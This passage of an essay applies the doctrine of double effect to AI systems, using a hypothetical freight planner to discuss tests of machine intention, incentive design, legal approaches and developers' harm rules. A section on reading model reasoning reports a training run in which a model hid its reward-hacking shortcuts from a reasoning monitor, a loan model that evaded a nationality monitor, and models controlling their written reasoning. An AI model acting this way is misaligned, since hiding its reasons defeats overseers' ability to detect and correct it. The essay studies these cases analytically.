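A defender of double effect would want these answers, but the last one depends on choosing a sensible alternative. If the only alternative to Plan B were leaving the lorries on their old routes, guaranteeing the motorists' deaths would clear a road that no lorry was going to use. The score would be −2, and the planner would apparently not intend the deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss this problem and let the person applying the test choose the alternatives, so people can still disagree about which choice is fair.

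The test also does not solve the closeness problem. The result for Plan B assumes that the deaths themselves lead the police to clear the road. If the police respond to the sight of a wreck instead, guaranteeing the deaths without a wreck would leave the road blocked. The planner would then intend the crash but not the deaths, which is the same excuse Foot's cavers gave.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its score. An inspector can use this to rule out some intentions quickly. For example, a planner that ignores deaths entirely can't intend them, because they don't affect its score. The check doesn't clear a planner that loses points for deaths, so the inspector has to work through the numbers to show that it doesn't intend them. It can therefore be easier to show that a callous planner has no intention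 to kill than to show the same about a careful one.

The results change if the planner scores the whole future. Suppose four of the people who die after the rerouting would each have caused a crash that killed three others if they had lived. Guaranteeing those four deaths on the old routes would kill 4 people and save 12, for a net gain of 8 lives. The old routes would then be exactly as good as Plan A, so by this definition the planner intends the four deaths. It would not intend them if its score depended only on the 10 patients. Its forecast is the same in both cases, so an inspector who reads only the forecast can't tell which deaths it intends.

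### Testing real systems

Inspectors usually can't see a machine's objective or beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the test, in which observers hold an outcome fixed and watch whether the machine changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for an ideal agent that always adapts perfectly to changes and chooses a plan only if it is strictly better than the alternatives.

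Their clearest demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level and collects a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. With a coin directly in front of it, the agent was guaranteed to get the coin but still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't been running right in order to get the coin. A second agent had trained on levels with the coin in many different places. In the same test, this agent no longer headed for the end, so it had intended to get the coin.

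The two agents would have looked identical on the original levels. It is therefore dangerous to infer a machine's aims from its performance in the conditions it trained on. (Strictly, the experiment shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for the first agent to run right. Ward and colleagues say that checking every combination of reasons isn't feasible in practice.)

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped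 hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not an apple. The test can also identify a means to a goal. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys.

The test gave an implausible result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive into English. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implied that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised this from the start, and the extra sentence made it give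 more weight to avoiding harm. They think its teaching the user may have been intentional in the second case but not in the first. The problem in both cases is that the extra sentence was meant to fix one outcome but also changed something else.

That problem would be much worse with a far-sighted planner. An inspector could tell the planner that a fatal accident has already closed the road and see whether it cancels the staged crash. This is a good test if the planner scores only today's deliveries. But if it scores the next several decades, almost any news will change its forecast of later deaths and rescues, and probably its choice of route. The inspector would then have to conclude that the planner intended nearly everything.

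### Removing the reason to cause harm

Developers could instead try to build a system that has no reason to use a harm as a means. In "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt describe how to do this for parts of the world they call *delicate*, such as a user's opinions, which an agent shouldn't manipulate to raise its score. They train the agent to maximise only those effects of its actions on its score that do not pass through the delicate part.

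For the freight planner, the delicate part would be whether people live or die. To score Plan B, the training process would work out how many deliveries the crash would produce if it didn't affect whether anyone lived. If the road clears only because people have died, that number is zero, so the planner has no reason to stage the crash. Plan A still gets full credit for its deliveries because they don't depend on the pedestrians' deaths. The method removes the incentive to kill people as a means to deliveries, but it doesn't stop the planner from killing them as a side effect.

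It could even make side effects worse. If nothing that passes through people's deaths affects the score, the deaths don't count against a plan either, and the planner has no reason to prefer an empty street to a crowded one. To avoid this, the developers would have to ignore the *benefits* that come from people's deaths while still counting the deaths themselves. The result would resemble Nye's objective version of double effect, except that the planner would give such benefits no weight, while Nye gives them much less weight. Like his version, it doesn't require anyone to find out what the agent intends. But developers would still have to decide what to mark as delicate. If they mark only deaths, a planner could have a reason to stage a crash that injures people badly enough to close the road.

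### Whether machines have intentions to find

Some lawyers think courts should not look for a machine's intentions at all. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI agents, at least current ones, don't have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, people could escape it by having AI programs act for them. They would instead hold the people behind the program responsible under objective standards, which are already common in other areas of law. A court would ask whether the city took reasonable care in using the freight planner, regardless of what the planner was trying to do.

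This is a sensible way to ensure that someone pays compensation, and it avoids most of the tests' difficulties. It is less clear how it would treat Plan B. If reasonable care means weighing expected harm against expected benefit, it would treat the two plans the same, since each kills 2 people and saves 10. A court could add a rule against staging crashes, but it would need a reason for treating the crash as worse than the crowded street. The obvious reason is that the crash uses the people it kills. A judge could see that from the plan itself, without deciding whether software has a mind.

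In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a set of factors for deciding when the law should, for a specific purpose, treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making the system a legal person. They apply these factors to recent lawsuits, including wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to measure how much a system behaves like something with intentions. They agree that it can't bear legal duties and make no claim that it is conscious. Evaluators would give it 0 to 4 points on each of five qualities:

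- purpose, or pursuing a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting things without being asked
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan despite interruptions
- coherence, or choosing means that fit its ends

The average score places a system at one of five levels, and systems at higher levels would get closer human oversight. In a hypothetical example, a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, which puts it at the second-highest level. The lawyer might then have to approve the contracts' key clauses.

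Nobody has validated this measure, which Chiappetta and Mahari present as a proposal. They warn that human scorers may disagree and that systems might behave differently during evaluation. The score also describes a system in general, while double effect concerns the intention behind a particular choice. The same planner would therefore get the same score whether it had just chosen Plan A or Plan B.

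The average score depends directly on foresight. Suppose a planner scores 4 for purpose, commitment and coherence but only 2 for volition and foresight, giving an average of 3.2. If a better forecasting model raises its foresight to 4, the average becomes 3.6, just enough for the highest level. On this approach, a more far-sighted agent calls for more supervision even if its aims haven't changed. That seems reasonable, because its mistakes and successes will both have wider effects. Chiappetta and Mahari also mention limiting how far ahead a system plans to reduce its foresight. This would be a risky way to make the freight planner safer, since it might no longer predict the deaths its lorries would cause.

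### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, so an inspector might look for their intentions there. If the planner writes that it needs two people to die so that the police will close the road, the inspector does not need to test its intentions with hypothetical guarantees.

But developers can easily spoil this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high grade without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model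 failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, but it is a clear warning to anyone training a freight planner. Developers who penalise the planner for writing that it needs someone to die may get one that stages crashes without mentioning why.

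Even without such a penalty, a model may be able to choose what its reasoning reveals. Cheng notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control their written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

Researchers have also tried to detect deceptive intentions in a model's internal activity. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet tell how well such detectors work, because checking one requires examples in which we already know whether the model meant to deceive. They compare the problem to interpreting the behaviour of a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it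 may only have learned that whining gets the door opened.

One example from Smith and colleagues closely resembles Google's training run. Researchers trained a model to assess loan applications on data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries, so it learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have been planning to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may merely have picked up a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues suspect a habit, but say finding out would take further investigation. They also think that in the worst case there may be no definite answer about what a current language model believes or intends.

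The best way to distinguish a habit from a plan is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. Smith and colleagues recommend this for language models, and Ward and colleagues do something close to it. The method is slow, and prompts can change a model's beliefs in ways the experimenter did not want, as the translation case showed, but it doesn't rely on the model's own account of its reasons.

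### What developers tell their models about harm

AI companies have to instruct their models about harm without waiting for a reliable test of intention. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, mostly tells Claude to use judgment, weighing factors such as how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, and how much difference Claude's help would make. Claude should also consider whether it would cause the harm directly or only distantly, for example by helping someone who then chooses to do harm. The document treats being a distant cause as bad, but less bad than being the direct one.

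None of these factors depends on whether Claude intends the harm. They are close to the standards in the old Catholic manuals, which also included how bad, how certain and how close an effect was, and how much it depended on the act. Under both sets of standards, distance reduces the weight of a harm much less once an agent can predict that harm precisely.

The constitution also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone to build weapons capable of mass casualties. These apply when Claude knows that it would be doing the forbidden thing, or thinks it quite likely, so Claude can't excuse itself by saying that it was aiming at something else. Boyle thought a ban on harm with no exceptions had to be a ban on intending it, because otherwise nobody could obey it. Anthropic's prohibitions avoid this problem because they cover only a few kinds of action and don't require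 Claude to prevent others from doing these things, so Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing. Refusing works for an assistant that people can briefly do without, but it is a worse option for a planner that already runs a city's lorries, because people would also die if the lorries kept to their old routes.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, say that a model acting in the world on a user's behalf should keep unintended side effects small, take particular care over any that are hard to reverse, and tell the user about them. This is similar to the duty to minimise harm that usually comes with double effect. The document also tells models not to act solely to benefit humanity unless instructed to. A freight planner that followed this rule would not choose routes for the lives they might save decades from now, so it would have less reason to want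 any of the later deaths.

### Programming a machine to do what a person may not

These instructions treat the model much like a conscientious person. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) argue that this can be a mistake. They reject the claim that people may program a machine to do something only if an impartial human would be allowed to do it in the same situation. In their view, machines we can build today have no moral duties, so we should assess the decision to program the machine in a certain way. That decision can have different effects from the act itself, and the people making it usually know less about who will be harmed.

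Public knowledge of how robots are programmed can affect whether the programming is permissible. Suppose a police force programs its robots to respond to any kidnapping with so much force that the kidnappers and hostages all die. If everyone knows this, there may never be another kidnapping. Francis and Karhu think programming the robots this way may well be permissible, although it would be wrong for an officer to order such an attack during an actual kidnapping.

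Their other main argument is more relevant to forecasts. Three unconscious patients have a disease that will soon develop into one of three forms, each equally likely. Whichever form it takes, one patient will be immune and the other two will die. A drug would cure those two but kill the one who would have lived, and a robot must give it to all three or to none.

If a doctor already knows which of three patients is immune to a disease, giving the drug means knowingly killing a healthy person to save the other two, and most people would object. But if a robot's programmers must decide before the disease develops whether it will give the drug, the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from 2 in 3 to 1 in 3. Francis and Karhu think the programmers may program the robot to give it, even though the robot will know who will die when it does so.

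The death is an unintended side effect in both versions of this example, because the drug would cure the other two patients just as well if the third survived. The versions differ in whether the person deciding knows who will die. Francis and Karhu support their conclusion by imagining a separate drug for each patient. If nobody knew who was immune, it would be absurd to refuse Ali a drug that halved his risk of death, and equally absurd to refuse the other two theirs. Giving all three drugs then has the same result as giving the single one.

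The philosopher Johann Frick objects that a procedure must be justifiable to everyone at every stage, including the stages a machine carries out. Otherwise a doctor would be allowed to start an automatic process that chose 10 of 100 paralysed children by lottery and killed them in experiments to cure the other 90. This seems monstrous, even though every child might have accepted the gamble beforehand. Francis and Karhu reply that the wrong lies in killing children so as to experiment on them, not in using a machine. It seems just as bad to press a button that kills 10 children at random and then learn the cure from their bodies, although nobody imposes a burden on an identified child after the button is pressed. Their view is close to double effect's objection to harm as a means, and it suggests that Plan B would still be wrong even if the city programmed the planner before anyone knew who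 would be in the crash.

Francis and Karhu's argument is more helpful for Plan A. When the city first installs the planner, nobody knows who will be a patient and who will be a pedestrian, and a policy of taking the fastest route might reduce everyone's risk of death. This could justify programming the planner to accept side effects that a human dispatcher, looking at two people in the road, would have to refuse. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an ambulance that will not brake for a pedestrian if it has enough patients on board, which is a difficult case for anyone who pushes this reasoning far. Francis and Karhu mention the case but claim only that an action has *some* justification if it was in everyone's interest beforehand.

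They also have to explain what the programmers should do if they learn who will die while they can still intervene. It would be irrational to set up the robot and then rush to stop it. One answer is to restrict the argument to machines that nobody can override. Another is that a fair procedure may justify letting the result stand, as when people divide something by lottery and keep to the draw.

Both answers raise problems for the freight planner. Its operators need to be able to stop it if it goes wrong, and an excellent forecast would give them the victims' names well before the lorries left. They may not be able to rely on the fairness of the original decision, either. A lottery is fair partly because nobody knows the result when they agree to it, and a planner that can forecast several decades ahead might have predicted the result on the day the city installed it.
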